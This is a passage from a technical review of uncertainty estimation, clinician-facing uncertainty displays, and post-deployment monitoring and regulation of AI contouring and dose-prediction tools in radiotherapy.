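Far fewer studies have calculated uncertainty for dose than for contours. Schneider and colleagues tested dropout, an ensemble and mean variance estimation on a network that replaces the slow physical simulation of dose on an MRI-guided treatment machine. Mean variance estimation needs only one run and gives the network a second output, trained to predict the size of the network's error.

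Before calibration, the errors were several times larger than the uncertainties from dropout and the ensemble implied. After calibration on ten separate patients, the uncertainties from all three methods matched the size of the errors fairly well, and those from mean variance estimation matched best.

The team then set a limit for each method. Software would flag any beam segment above the limit and recalculate it with the full simulation. A segment failed if fewer than 95% of its points agreed with the simulation to within 3% or 3 mm. The team aimed for a failure rate of 10% among the accepted segments and tested the limits on separate patients.

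| Method | Segments accepted | Failures among accepted segments | Share of all failures flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 45% | 7.2% | 77% | About 10 times |
| Mean variance estimation | 60% | 7.5% | 66% | About the same |
| Ensemble of six | 77% | 9.1% | 49% | About 6 times |

These figures imply that about 14% of all segments failed, which would have been the failure rate if every segment had been accepted. The ensemble reduced the rate among accepted segments only to 9.1% and missed half of the failures. Dropout caught more failures but sent over half of the segments back to the slow calculation, which removes much of the benefit of using a fast network.

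Results are similarly mixed for networks that predict dose at the start of automatic planning. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which the correlation between uncertainty and actual error was 0.55 in the tissue outside the PTV but only 0.27 inside it, where an underdose could leave tumour alive. Tan and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.69. Both groups also turned the uncertainty into a range around the dose-volume curve, which shows how much of an organ receives each dose. For example, instead of a single figure of 18%, a planner could see that between 15% and 22% of a rectum might receive 50 Gy. The range covers errors in the predicted dose but not errors in the rectum's contour.

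## How uncertainty is shown and how clinicians respond to it

Uncertainty estimates help patients only if they lead reviewers to better decisions. In two experiments, clinicians edited contours with and without an uncertainty map, an image showing the model's uncertainty at each voxel. In the first, three of four oncologists worked faster with the map, but they always edited without it first, so practice may explain the difference. The other experiment controlled for practice, and the map made no measurable difference. Neither experiment tested whether a map helps clinicians catch serious errors.

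### Ways to show uncertainty

Suppose a model contours a man's rectum on 30 slices and is unsure about the front wall on four of them, where gas has blurred the image. Software could show this at three levels of detail:

- **Organ:** one red light, or a figure such as 87%, for the whole rectum
- **Slice:** a light or a figure for each slice, with four of the lights red
- **Voxel:** a contour that turns red along the front wall on those four slices, or a band of graded colour around it

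A single light shows the reviewer that the rectum needs attention but not where. The coloured contour shows where, but only if the reviewer opens the right slices.

A two-level display, such as red and green, needs a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, voxels with an uncertainty of 0.29 and 0.31 get different colours, while voxels at 0.31 and 0.90 look the same. A continuous scale shows how far apart these values are, but each reviewer must then decide how much uncertainty is worrying. The software can also add isodose lines, which join points that receive the same dose, so the reviewer can see whether an uncertain edge lies in a high-dose area.

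Another option is to show several plausible contours. Drawing all of an ensemble's contours on one image quickly clutters it. *Visual Analysis of Contour Ensembles in the Context of Radiotherapy* (Chaves-de-Plaza, 2025) describes a faster way to compute contour boxplots, which summarise the set by its most central contour, a band around it and any outliers. The summary can mislead if the contours fall into distinct groups, for instance because the hospitals that supplied the training data draw an organ differently. The dissertation therefore also proposes a method that finds the groups and summarises each one separately.

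Oncologists can use the model's uncertainty when drawing a tumour's contour. Ziegfeld (2022), in *Designing a User Interface for Semi-Automatic Tumor Segmentation*, built a prototype for throat cancer at the university hospital in Groningen. The oncologist moves through contours at different levels of certainty and picks the one closest to their own view of the tumour's edge. Oncologists who tried it found it easy to use, and the uncertainty map generally helped them understand the model's predictions.

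### What clinicians prefer

Huet-Dastarac and colleagues showed ten designs to oncologists and radiographers at three Dutch hospitals and one Belgian hospital, all of which already used automatic contouring. The paper gives the number of participants as 16, though its table lists 19. Most had used automatic contours for at least a year but were unfamiliar with uncertainty estimates. After the presenters explained the idea, everyone agreed it would be useful.

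Participants scored each design from 0 to 5 overall and for ease of use, training needed and the time they expected to save. In the last column below, 5 means the design needs almost no training.

| Design | Level | Overall score | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour in two colours | Voxel | 3.87 | 3.53 |
| Red or green light | Organ | 3.23 | 3.73 |
| Contour in graded colours | Voxel | 3.20 | 2.67 |
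| Graded map around the contour | Voxel | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| Red or green light | Slice | 1.79 to 3.11 | 3.60 |
| Highlighted area above a threshold | Voxel | 1.79 to 3.11 | 2.60 |
| Graded map with isodose lines | Voxel | 1.79 to 3.11 | Not stated |
| Red or green light with isodose lines | Slice | 1.79 | Not stated |
| Percentage | Slice | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| Percentage | Organ | 1.73 | 2.17 |

(The paper's text gives no exact overall score for three designs, so the table shows the range in which they must fall.)

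The participants mainly disliked having to interpret a number. Many said they had a "binary mind" and that, without an agreed threshold, two people would read the same percentage differently. The level of detail does not explain the ranking, because the organ-level light came second and the organ-level percentage came last. Graded colours on the contour lost fewer points, perhaps because a reviewer can compare parts of the line without knowing what the percentages mean.

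They also thought a green light for a whole organ might save time by letting a reviewer skip it, whereas a reviewer with 30 green slice lights would still have to go through all 30 slices. Groups at several hospitals therefore suggested combining the two most popular designs. The software would first show one light per organ, then the two-colour contour for any organ with a red light. The study did not test this combination.

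These scores measure preference, not the quality of decisions. The participants saw illustrations and written descriptions instead of a working display, so their scores for time saved were guesses. Some discussed the designs with each other while scoring, and some gave only 0s and 5s. People can also dislike something that helps them. In Houston, most physicists disliked the 90-item checklist, although they found more errors with it.

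### Four oncologists and 35 prostate cases

Rogowski and colleagues tested a working uncertainty display at Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden. Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of contouring experience edited AI contours of the prostate CTV and the rectum on MRI scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they edited the original AI contours again, this time with a blue-to-red map showing how much the ten models in the ensemble disagreed about each voxel. The oncologists could fade the map in and out over the scan.

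| Oncologist | Median time per patient without the map | Change with the map | Median Dice coefficient between the AI draft and the edited CTV, without and with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 minutes (estimated) | None (estimated) | 0.98 and 0.98 |
| C | 4.5 minutes | −0.7 minutes (−15%) | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| D | 7.0 minutes | −1.0 minute (−14%) | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| E | 6.0 minutes | −2.0 minutes (−33%) | 0.97 and 1.00 |

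Rogowski and colleagues found that the uncertainty map changed the oncologists' editing most where uncertainty was lowest, from 0 to 0.1 on a scale that ended at 0.5. There, the four oncologists together changed 50% fewer prostate voxels with the map than without it. Rogowski and colleagues had expected them to concentrate on the areas of high uncertainty. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

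Fewer edits are an improvement only if the skipped edits were unnecessary. Oncologist E saved the most time and left the prostate drafts almost unchanged, which could mean that E handled correct drafts more efficiently or approved incorrect ones more quickly. The experiment had no independent reference contour, so it cannot show which happened.

The map may also have led to more editing in some places. In one patient, E added a highly uncertain part of the rectum that E had left out the first time.

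Practice may explain the extra speed, because the map always came second. The oncologists had already edited all 35 cases once, and may have remembered some of them or become less inclined to make small corrections. Practice doesn't obviously explain why they left the areas of low uncertainty alone in particular, although those areas may have had the most edits to begin with. Neither explanation fits the rectum well, since both practice and the map should have reduced the edits there too.

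The oncologists' opinions of the map did not reliably predict how they worked with it. Three found it helpful. Oncologist D did not, and felt less confident about both structures when using it, but worked 14% faster. As a group, the oncologists edited their prostate contours less with the map but were slightly less confident in them.

### Six clinicians and ten rectal cases

A second experiment used a counterbalanced design, so practice could not favour the map as it could in Lund. In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians edited CTVs for ten patients with rectal cancer. A congress abstract in *ESTRO 2026* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that each clinician edited ten contours in each of two phases, two months apart. In both phases, five contours came with a map and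 five without, and the order of the patients was random.

The median editing time was 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 minutes without it. The amount of editing was also similar. Repetition had a much larger effect:

| | First phase | Second phase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median editing time | 6.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes | −45% |
| Amount of editing | 3.0 cm³ | 1.1 cm³ | −63% |

Both changes are larger than those in Lund, so practice could account for the whole Lund result. That is not certain, because the Lund oncologists edited 35 cases in their first round and had more time to get used to the task before the map appeared.

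A small time saving could have gone undetected because the clinicians completed 120 edits, half with the map, and their times varied widely (±3.3 minutes). If this figure is a standard deviation and the edits are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.2 minutes. Two of the three savings measured in Lund were smaller than that, at 1 minute or less.

In questionnaires and interviews, the clinicians said their editing depended more on workload, mood, memory and the anchoring effect of the first contour than on the map. They had little trust in the map and used it mainly to confirm what they already thought.

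Poor maps do not explain this lack of trust, because the team made them from real disagreement between clinicians. Five clinicians had contoured each patient for an earlier study. The team picked one of the five contours at random, presented it as the AI contour and made the map from the variation between all five. It told the participants that a model had produced both. A map from a real model could easily be less informative, so this was a fairly favourable test of showing clinicians such maps. However, the contours were already good, and the participating clinicians thought that a map they trusted might help more with poor ones.

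### A display that reorders the slices

Software can also direct the reviewer to the slices most likely to contain an important error. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, built such a display for head and neck organs and tried it with an oncologist and a radiographer at a Dutch proton therapy centre. The software ranked the slices of each organ by a priority score:

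priority = w₁ × uncertainty + w₂ × dose + w₃ × error

The clinicians chose the weights. For the error term, the team used the actual difference between the AI contours and the hospital's own, which software would not have in routine use. The team told the clinicians only that an automatic method had computed the error. The radiographer gave the error term a weight of 0 and the oncologist gave it 10%, so they almost ignored the most accurate information on the screen. They gave weights of 50% and 65% to dose, which they already used to set priorities in adaptive treatment.

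The oncologist and the radiographer had five minutes for each task, and both found it tiring to follow the ranking. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical", and ended up going through one organ's list from lowest to highest priority. The radiographer kept returning to the usual slice-by-slice order. Reading adjacent slices in sequence helps clinicians picture the organ in three dimensions, and a ranked list breaks that sequence.

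Two clinicians are too few for firm conclusions, and the radiographer accidentally saw the same patient in both parts of the test. The team therefore simulated the review of six organs in 42 patients. The simulated clinician spent about 4 seconds inspecting each slice, plus time for corrections. Some runs added 4 seconds per slice because of the jumping.

| Slices reviewed | Number of slices | Share of errors on those slices | Total time with no delay from jumping | Total time with 4 extra seconds per slice |
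|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in order | 140 | 100% | 17.3 minutes | – |
| Only those with an error | 98 | 100% | 14.3 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| Only those above the organ's dose limit | 96 | 68% | 11.0 minutes | 17.2 minutes |

Even with the perfect error detector assumed in the second row, the clinician saves only 181 seconds over 98 slices, so the benefit disappears if jumping between slices adds about 2 seconds per slice. Selection by dose saves more time, partly because the simulated clinician never corrects the errors on the skipped slices. For the brainstem, the selected slices contained only 20% of the errors. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues suggest showing groups of adjacent slices instead of single ones, which might reduce the delay from jumping.

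### Serious errors

None of these studies shows whether uncertainty displays help clinicians catch serious errors. The Lund contours needed little correction, and the selection criteria excluded patients with metal hip implants, who are among those most likely to have a bad contour. If gross failures occurred at the 1.2% rate found in Liverpool, a set of 70 contours would have a 43% chance of containing none. In the rectal cancer experiment, clinicians rather than AI had drawn every contour. The Delft study tested its display on real AI errors, but the two clinicians only marked slices for correction, and the simulation assumed that a reviewer corrects every error on a slice they open.

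None of the studies planted errors either. The Houston experiments did, but their reviewers had no uncertainty display. A useful test would include planted errors both where the model's uncertainty is high and where it is low, and would compare reviewers with and without the uncertainty map.

The confident errors matter because an uncertainty map could make reviewers worse at finding them. Suppose that reviewers without a map correct 60% of the wrong voxels, and that 30% of the wrong voxels lie in areas of low uncertainty, the upper end of the range in van Lente and colleagues' study. If the map halves the correction rate in those areas to 30%, reviewers must correct 73% of the other wrong voxels to do as well as before. The Lund result makes this a realistic concern, though it does not show that the skipped edits were needed.

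Such an experiment would have to be larger than previous ones. To show reliably that a map raises error detection from 70% to 85%, researchers would need about 120 chances to find an error with the map and 120 without it (80% power, 5% significance level). The Houston checklist study had 40 of each.

### Designing a display

Most advice on designing these displays comes from interviews, simulations and reasoning, since so few experiments exist.

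Each department should agree on its own uncertainty thresholds. Participants in Huet-Dastarac and colleagues' study asked for this, including those at the one hospital that preferred a continuous scale. It also makes sense technically, because the same uncertainty value can mean different things in different products. *Leveraging network uncertainty to identify regions in rectal cancer clinical target volume* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2025) links uncertainty to the places where a contour is likely to need manual edits, and a department can do something similar with its commissioning cases.

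Suppose that 15 of 300 parotid contours needed a correction that would change the plan. One threshold flags 60 contours, including 12 of the 15. A lower threshold flags 120, including 14. The department has to decide whether finding two more errors justifies 60 more detailed reviews, which is a clinical decision that a developer shouldn't make alone.

**The meaning of no flag.** Staff need to know what they may assume about an unflagged contour. A concern raised in Lund was that inexperienced oncologists might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas. A green light probably discourages such edits more than a neutral label such as "not flagged", because people usually take green as permission to go ahead. None of the studies compared the two.

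The department can also measure how often unflagged contours contain important errors, though a small sample is weak evidence here, as it is in commissioning. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, staff would have to check 299 unflagged contours and find no important errors. Until a department has such evidence, it should use the flags to decide where reviewers spend extra time, while still having them review every contour.

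**Colours.** Huet-Dastarac and colleagues told participants that the colours were only examples, so the score of 3.87 is not evidence for red and green. About 8% of men of northern European descent have difficulty telling red from green. A dashed line for the uncertain parts would avoid this problem and leave colour free to identify the organ. Rogowski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which oncologists preferred a rainbow scale for tumour probability, but this is also only a preference.

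A graded scale should stay the same for every patient. If the software rescales the colours to each scan, the most uncertain voxel turns red even when the contour is excellent. The Lund team prevented this by adding a small block with the maximum value of 0.5 at the bottom of every slice, so the planning software always used the same range.

**Time limits in adaptive treatment.** While the patient is on the couch, an organ-level flag is probably the best starting point. Participants in Huet-Dastarac and colleagues' study said that it could help them skip structures that need no review, and that voxel-level detail suited initial planning better. Their later scores for the two settings did not differ significantly, so this preference may be weak. Experience at the Dutch proton centre suggests that software should keep the slices in their normal order and mark the doubtful ones, so that the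 reviewer doesn't have to jump between slices.

In *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort*, Eek, van Aalst and colleagues (2026) estimated how much an uncertainty threshold could reduce editing in online adaptive prostate treatment. In scans from ten patients, they replaced the labels of the most uncertain voxels, those above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with labels from manual contours. The Dice coefficient rose from 0.80 to 0.87, the remaining editing fell by half, and the error in the target dose fell by about half.

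These are best-case figures because the simulated corrections were perfect. On average, the doctors in Essen removed only about 30% of the error from a faulty draft. If reviewers did no better in the flagged areas, an improvement of 50% would shrink to about 15%. Errors below the threshold would also remain unless someone reviewed the rest of the contour.

**Uncertainty that does not affect the dose.** Some of Huet-Dastarac and colleagues' participants wanted the software to hide uncertainty in low-dose areas, or to show a green light if an edit would not change the dose. This would shorten the review and spare staff the isodose lines, which most participants expected to be too much information. But green could then mean either that the model is confident or that an error there would be harmless. A third colour, such as grey, would distinguish the two.

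Software that hides uncertainty in low-dose areas also has to use the right dose. If the plan is final, an uncertain edge in an area that receives 5 Gy may hardly matter. But during adaptation, staff review the contours before the optimiser makes the new plan, so the only dose available comes from an earlier plan. If the new contour leaves out part of an organ, the optimiser may send more radiation through that part, even if it received little before. If the uncertainty there is hidden, staff could miss the error that causes the overdose.

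The predicted effect of an edit on dose would be a better basis for hiding uncertainty than the dose level alone. *Predicting the dosimetric impact of local manual adjustments* (van Aalst, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for head and neck organs. The department would still have to test such predictions on difficult cases, because an error could hide a contour that needs correction.

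### What current products show

Most clinicians who use a commercial contouring tool probably see a finished contour with no indication of uncertainty. In 2024, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues wrote that the lack of this information might hinder the use of commercial models, and that its introduction into commercial planning systems was still a distant prospect. Maruccio and colleagues reported in 2026 that uncertainty maps were still not part of clinical workflows. In another *ESTRO 2026* abstract, a group partly based in Tübingen lists the absence of built-in uncertainty estimates among the reasons contour errors may go undetected. None of these groups surveyed individual products, so some manufacturers may have added an uncertainty display.

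A hospital with its own model can display uncertainty in its existing software. Rogowski and colleagues saved their uncertainty map in the format of a PET scan, which the oncologists could overlay on the MRI in Eclipse, Varian's planning system. A hospital that buys a contouring tool can do the same only if the manufacturer gives it access to the uncertainty values or to the outputs of the separate models.

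If a manufacturer offers a confidence score or a coloured contour, the department should ask what the value measures, which patients the manufacturer used to set the threshold and how many important errors fell below it. It should also ask whether the threshold changes when the software is updated. A new model can produce different uncertainty values for the same scan, so the new version may show green where the old one showed red, even if the contour has not improved.

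## Detecting a misbehaving tool in routine use

Once a tool is in routine use, a department has to stop individual bad contours and plans before they reach a patient, and notice when the tool as a whole has changed. If a tool's gross failure rate rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, each failure still looks much like the earlier ones, so a reviewer who corrects a bad parotid contour cannot tell from that case alone that such contours are now three times as common. De Biase and colleagues cite a review that distinguishes case-specific quality assurance, which assesses each patient's contours, from routine quality assurance, which periodically assesses the model.

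### Stopping one bad case

A short script can check the scan file before the tool processes the scan. The file normally records the type of scan, the slice thickness, the patient's date of birth and whether the patient lay face up or face down, so the script can stop a child's scan from going to an adult model. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance on auto-contouring lists other ways a patient can differ from the training data, such as earlier surgery, implants, contrast agent and bladder filling. Scan files often omit these, so someone has to enter them.

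A check of the patient position recorded in the scan file should have flagged the Beijing patients who lay on their backs. It would have missed the Liverpool patient whose head had rolled by 7 degrees, because the file records only the general position. It would also miss any scan with a wrong label.

An input check has to alert a person as well as block the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical child who has a brain haemorrhage. The hospital's AI tool moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but only for adults. The radiographer sees the bleed and assumes the tool will flag it, so the report comes hours late. In radiotherapy, the equivalent would be a blocked scan that waits unnoticed because staff expect the tool to contour it.

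After contouring, software can compare each organ's volume with the range in earlier patients. Suppose brainstem contours average 25 cm³ with a standard deviation of 3 cm³, and the software flags any contour below 19 cm³, two standard deviations below the mean. The tool could omit 24% of an average brainstem, or 37% of a 30 cm³ brainstem, without being flagged. About 2% of correct contours would also be flagged. A volume limit is nearly useless for the bladder, whose volume can vary several-fold with filling.

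Checks on shape are often more specific. A liver contour should be one connected piece without holes or missing slices, and should not overlap the stomach. These rules would have caught the fragmented and overlapping contours that Fan and colleagues found. Comparing the left and right parotids would probably have caught the Liverpool contour that stopped at the dental streaks.

A department can also run a second contouring model and raise an alarm when its contour differs too much from the tool's. This works only if the two models fail on different patients. In Fan and colleagues' study, two products missed large parts of stomachs that contained barium, so a hospital that compared them might have found that they agreed on an incomplete stomach. The second model's mistakes also cause alarms. If both models fail equally often and independently, about half of the alarms caused by a model failure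 are for contours that the clinical tool drew correctly.

Margins and prescriptions are easier to check automatically because the correct values are usually written down. Software can expand the CTV by the department's standard margin and measure the distance between the result and the PTV in the plan. The wrong margins in the Houston experiment were only 1 mm too small at the back of the prostate but 3 mm too small everywhere else. Checking the whole surface with a tolerance of about 1.5 mm should have caught these errors while allowing for small differences between planning programs. Software can also look up the prescribed dose and number of fractions in the hospital's list of approved schedules. It would reject 60 Gy in 30 fractions if the list for prostate contains only 60 Gy in 20. A wrong schedule that is on the list would pass, so the software should also compare the plan with the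 oncologist's signed prescription.

In tests, these checks have performed much less well than their logic suggests. The rule that Borden and colleagues considered for false heart contours would have removed 57% of the false hearts and 10% of the real ones. At the Liverpool failure rate, a check that performed equally well would catch about 68 of the 120 failures in 10,000 contours and raise nearly 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be right. Schneider and colleagues' uncertainty limits for predicted doses involved a similar trade-off, since the limit that caught the most failures also caused the most recalculation. A department should measure detection and false-alarm rates on its own commissioning cases before it relies on any automatic check.

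### Tracking what staff change

A department can easily count several signs that a tool has changed, including how often it returns no result, how long it takes, and how often staff delete a contour and start again. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to get processing times and failure rates from the manufacturer. These counts can reveal a broken connection or a crashed server, but not a tool that quickly returns slightly worse contours.

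Measuring the size of the edits gives more information. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* did this for head and neck organs. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic version at a hospital in Eindhoven. The planning system exports each patient's contours when the tool has just drawn them and again after the oncologist has approved the plan. A script compares the two versions using the Dice coefficient, surface Dice, the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance and the added path length, which is the length of outline that staff had to redraw.

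Each organ needs its own limits, because staff left 79% of left lung contours unchanged but only 2% of brainstem contours. The team set the limits two standard deviations either side of the mean, or at equivalent percentiles where the values did not follow a normal distribution. It adapted three rules from industrial quality control:

- An outlier is a contour that falls outside the limits on at least three of the four measures.
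- A shift is nine contours in a row on the same side of the organ's usual value, on any one measure.
- A drift is six contours in a row that each score higher, or each score lower, than the last.

In six months the system processed 3,093 contours and reported 93 outliers, or 3.0%. Staff investigated all of them and attributed 12 to human error. The rest included cases of unusual anatomy, such as fluid in the lungs. Because the team calculated the limits from the same contours, a few per cent would fall outside them however well the tool performed, so the 3.0% does not measure how often it failed.

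The system also reported 16 shifts. Four were in the humerus, the upper arm bone, and all four came after the hospital upgraded its planning system, RayStation, from version 12A to 2024B. This was almost certainly a real change, because the moving average for the humerus also went outside the limits and staff noticed the problem in their daily work. The other 12 shifts were temporary, and chance could explain most of them. If a stable tool's contours are equally likely to fall on either side of the usual value, nine in a row fall on the same side about once in 511 contours. That makes about six false alarms per measure in 3,093 contours. The team used four overlapping measures, which increases the total, but also allowed a small tolerance, which reduces it.

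van Acht and colleagues did not measure how many real problems the system would miss. The humerus result shows that it can detect one, but not that it does so sooner than the staff. The hospital contoured only 67 humeri in the six months, so nine in a row would take over three weeks. Van Acht's work had a grant from RaySearch, which makes RayStation.

### A control chart for failures

A control chart plots a count or measurement over time, with limits that a stable process should rarely cross. Suppose a department contours n organs a week and a proportion p of them are gross failures. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected count:

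upper limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

With 200 contours a week and a baseline failure rate of 1.2%, the department expects 2.4 failures. The standard deviation is √(2.4 × 0.988) = 1.54, so the limit is 2.4 + 3 × 1.54, or about 7. A week with eight or more failures exceeds it.

If the failure rate triples to 3.6%, the expected weekly count rises to 7.2. The count then exceeds the limit in about 43% of weeks, so detection takes 1 / 0.43 = 2.3 weeks on average. By then the tool will have produced about 17 gross failures. There is a 10% chance that four weeks pass without an alarm.

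The table shows the same calculation for departments of different sizes, all with a baseline of 1.2%.

| Contours a week | Failures that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average detection time if the rate doubles | Average detection time if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or more | 10 months | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 200 | 8 or more | 6 years | 9 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
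| 1,000 | 23 or more | 7 years | 1.6 weeks | 1 week |

A department with 50 contours a week detects a doubling of the failure rate about as quickly as one with 200, but only because it accepts far more false alarms. Hospitals that use the same version of a tool could detect a change sooner by pooling their counts, if they define a failure the same way. Pooling would not help with a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner.

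The calculation assumes that contours fail independently and that the department learns of every failure, but the department can count only the failures that reviewers find. If they find 70%, the baseline count is 1.7 a week instead of 2.4, and the department should calculate its limit from the lower number. It also has to set separate limits for common and rare organs, because a serious problem in ten humerus contours can go unnoticed among 190 good lung contours.

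### What falling edits mean

When staff make fewer edits, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful. The edit log looks the same in both cases, because a reviewer who approves everything without looking also records no edits.

Both effects appeared at Wang and colleagues' hospital in Beijing. The tool's drafts agreed much better with the final organ contours once oncologists started editing those drafts, although the software had not changed. When the hospital later replaced the model, the mean Dice coefficient between draft and final contour rose again, from 0.88 to 0.95. More reliance on the tool could have caused that rise too, but two senior oncologists also scored unedited contours for 21 patients without knowing which model had drawn them. They judged that 20 of the new model's 21 sets needed minor edits at most, compared with 6 of the old model's. The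 new model therefore probably explains much of the fall in editing after the replacement.

In Eindhoven, staff edited the contours less in routine use than they had during commissioning, though the differences were not statistically significant. Van Acht and colleagues mention automation bias but think it more likely that staff took extra care during commissioning. The hospital had also told staff not to spend long on edits that would not affect treatment.

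A department can narrow down why editing has fallen by having someone contour a few recent patients by hand each month without seeing the tool's draft. If the tool's contours agree no better with these than before, the fall probably comes from the reviewers or from a decision to skip harmless edits. Recording which reviewer made each edit would also help, because a new version of the tool should affect everyone's cases, while one person's growing trust in it affects only their own. Van Acht and colleagues suggest keeping such records to monitor automation bias and follow how new staff learn.

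### A fixed test set and the causes of change

A department can test the software without the influence of reviewers by keeping a library of scans with known results and rerunning the tool on them at intervals. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends doing this at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system, and adding cases to the library over time. Because the scans stay the same, even a small difference in the output means that the software or computer has changed. This can happen without a new version number. According to the guidance, new hardware, a different software library or less available memory can alter the output of the same model.

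Software can run this test overnight, so a year is a long interval between tests. With yearly testing alone, an unannounced change at a random time would go undetected for six months on average. At 200 contours a week, that is more than 5,000 contours. Once automated, a weekly test would take little staff time.

Old scans cannot reveal a problem caused by a new scanner, though. The table shows which methods are likely to detect the main kinds of change.

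| Change | Fixed test set | Tracking of edits | Input checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software version or server | Yes, at the next run | Yes, after enough patients | No |
| New scanner or image reconstruction | Only with new scans in the set | Yes | If they include the scanner's settings |
| New scan protocol or patient position | Only with new scans in the set | Yes | Often |
| New contouring guideline | Only if staff redraw the reference contours | Yes, if staff follow it | No |
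| New group of patients | Only with new patients in the set | Yes | Partly |
| Less careful reviewers | No | Edits fall, with no clear cause | No |

Changes to imaging are easy to overlook because another team often makes them. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that a department will probably test a new CT scanner thoroughly but may upgrade a scanner's reconstruction software without considering the effect on the contouring tool. Changes in which patients are treated can also affect how well a tool performs, partly because body fat between organs affects how well tools separate them.

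The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance describes a breast-screening AI tool that recommended recalling nearly half of all women, three times as many as before, after a routine software upgrade to the mammography system. The AI had not changed, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. A new threshold brought the recall rate back to normal. A contouring tool has no recall rate, so a similar fault might show up only as more editing of its contours.

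### Comparing successive versions

A regression test runs the old and new versions of a program on the same cases to check whether anything has got worse. Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, ran one on RayStation's contouring model after an upgrade from version 11B. The Eindhoven results show why a department should run the test separately for each organ. After the upgrade to 2024B, the heart had fewer outliers and the humerus had more, so an average over all organs could have hidden the decline in the humerus.

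Drawing new reference contours for every organ takes time. To reduce this work, Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, first compared three versions of Siemens's AI-Rad Companion (VA30, VA50 and VA60) with one another. The test covered 28 organs in CT scans from 109 people. They then compared the contours with ones drawn by oncologists only where the versions differed significantly. This efficiently finds what an update has changed, but it would miss errors that all three versions share.

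Even a modest update can affect decisions. The 2025 draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools* describes a program that measures lung nodules. Its old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of scans, and the differences in size were large enough to change the follow-up of about 20% of patients. These percentages come from a diagnostic tool and do not carry over to contouring, but they show how much two versions of the same product can differ.

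### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again. For changes it can foresee, the manufacturer can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each one, and the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make any change that stays within the plan without applying again.

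*GEHC nets FDA clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a contouring tool whose clearance includes a plan for future model updates covering additional anatomy. The FDA (2026) cleared a product called Contour ProtégéAI+ on 27 March 2026, which is probably the same clearance.

For hospitals, these plans may mean faster corrections but also more frequent updates. A model can pass the manufacturer's tests and still do worse on one hospital's contrast scans, so the hospital still needs to run its local regression test. Before buying, a department should ask what the plan allows the manufacturer to change, how much notice the manufacturer will give, and whether the department can postpone an update until it has tested the new version.

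### British guidance and the rule on software versions

The final guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, published in March 2026, separates the hospital's job from the manufacturer's. Manufacturers must by law carry out post-market surveillance, tracking how their devices perform after sale. Hospitals do what the guidance calls post-deployment monitoring. They should name a person responsible for it, who reports regularly to the clinical director. That person should track how staff use the tool, whether it processes all the scans it should, and how accurate its output is.

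The guidance sets no numerical limits. Each department decides how often to audit, how many cases to include and when to act, based on clinical risk. This is sensible, since a limit suited to the lungs would be wrong for the spinal cord, but a small department may not have anyone with the time or statistical knowledge to choose limits. The worked examples all come from diagnostic radiology, and the guidance refers readers to the 2024 document for contouring.

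Keeping a record of software versions is a legal requirement. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force in England, Wales and Scotland since 1 October 2024, require an employer's equipment inventory to give five details for software: the company, the brand name, the current version, the year of original installation and the year the current version entered clinical use. The Society of Radiographers points out that the new definition of equipment includes software that directly controls or influences the extent of a patient's exposure. The definition does not mention contouring, but contours help determine where the dose goes, so a department would be wise to include its contouring tool.

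The legal minimum is too coarse for investigating a fault. If a department installed two versions in 2026 and only one was faulty, the year does not show which patients had contours from the faulty version. The department also needs the exact date and time of each installation, the previous versions and any changes to settings. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that most tools write their version into the contour file but that other systems may drop this information when processing it. It advises archiving the original file after treatment.

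The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to monitor high-risk AI systems and keep their automatic logs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Van Acht and colleagues acknowledge that suppliers could reasonably be expected to provide the monitoring software, since building and maintaining it takes hospitals a lot of time.

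### What a trigger should specify

A trigger is a written rule for when monitoring results require action. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of an AI tool for collapsed lungs whose rate of disagreement with radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. That increase could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until the department understands the cause.

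The example also needs a sample size. If the true disagreement rate is still 3%, an audit of 100 cases finds eight or more disagreements only about 1% of the time. In an audit of 25 cases, two disagreements are enough to reach 8%, and at least that many occur by chance 17% of the time. The table gives a fuller version, with illustrative details, for the department with 200 contours a week.

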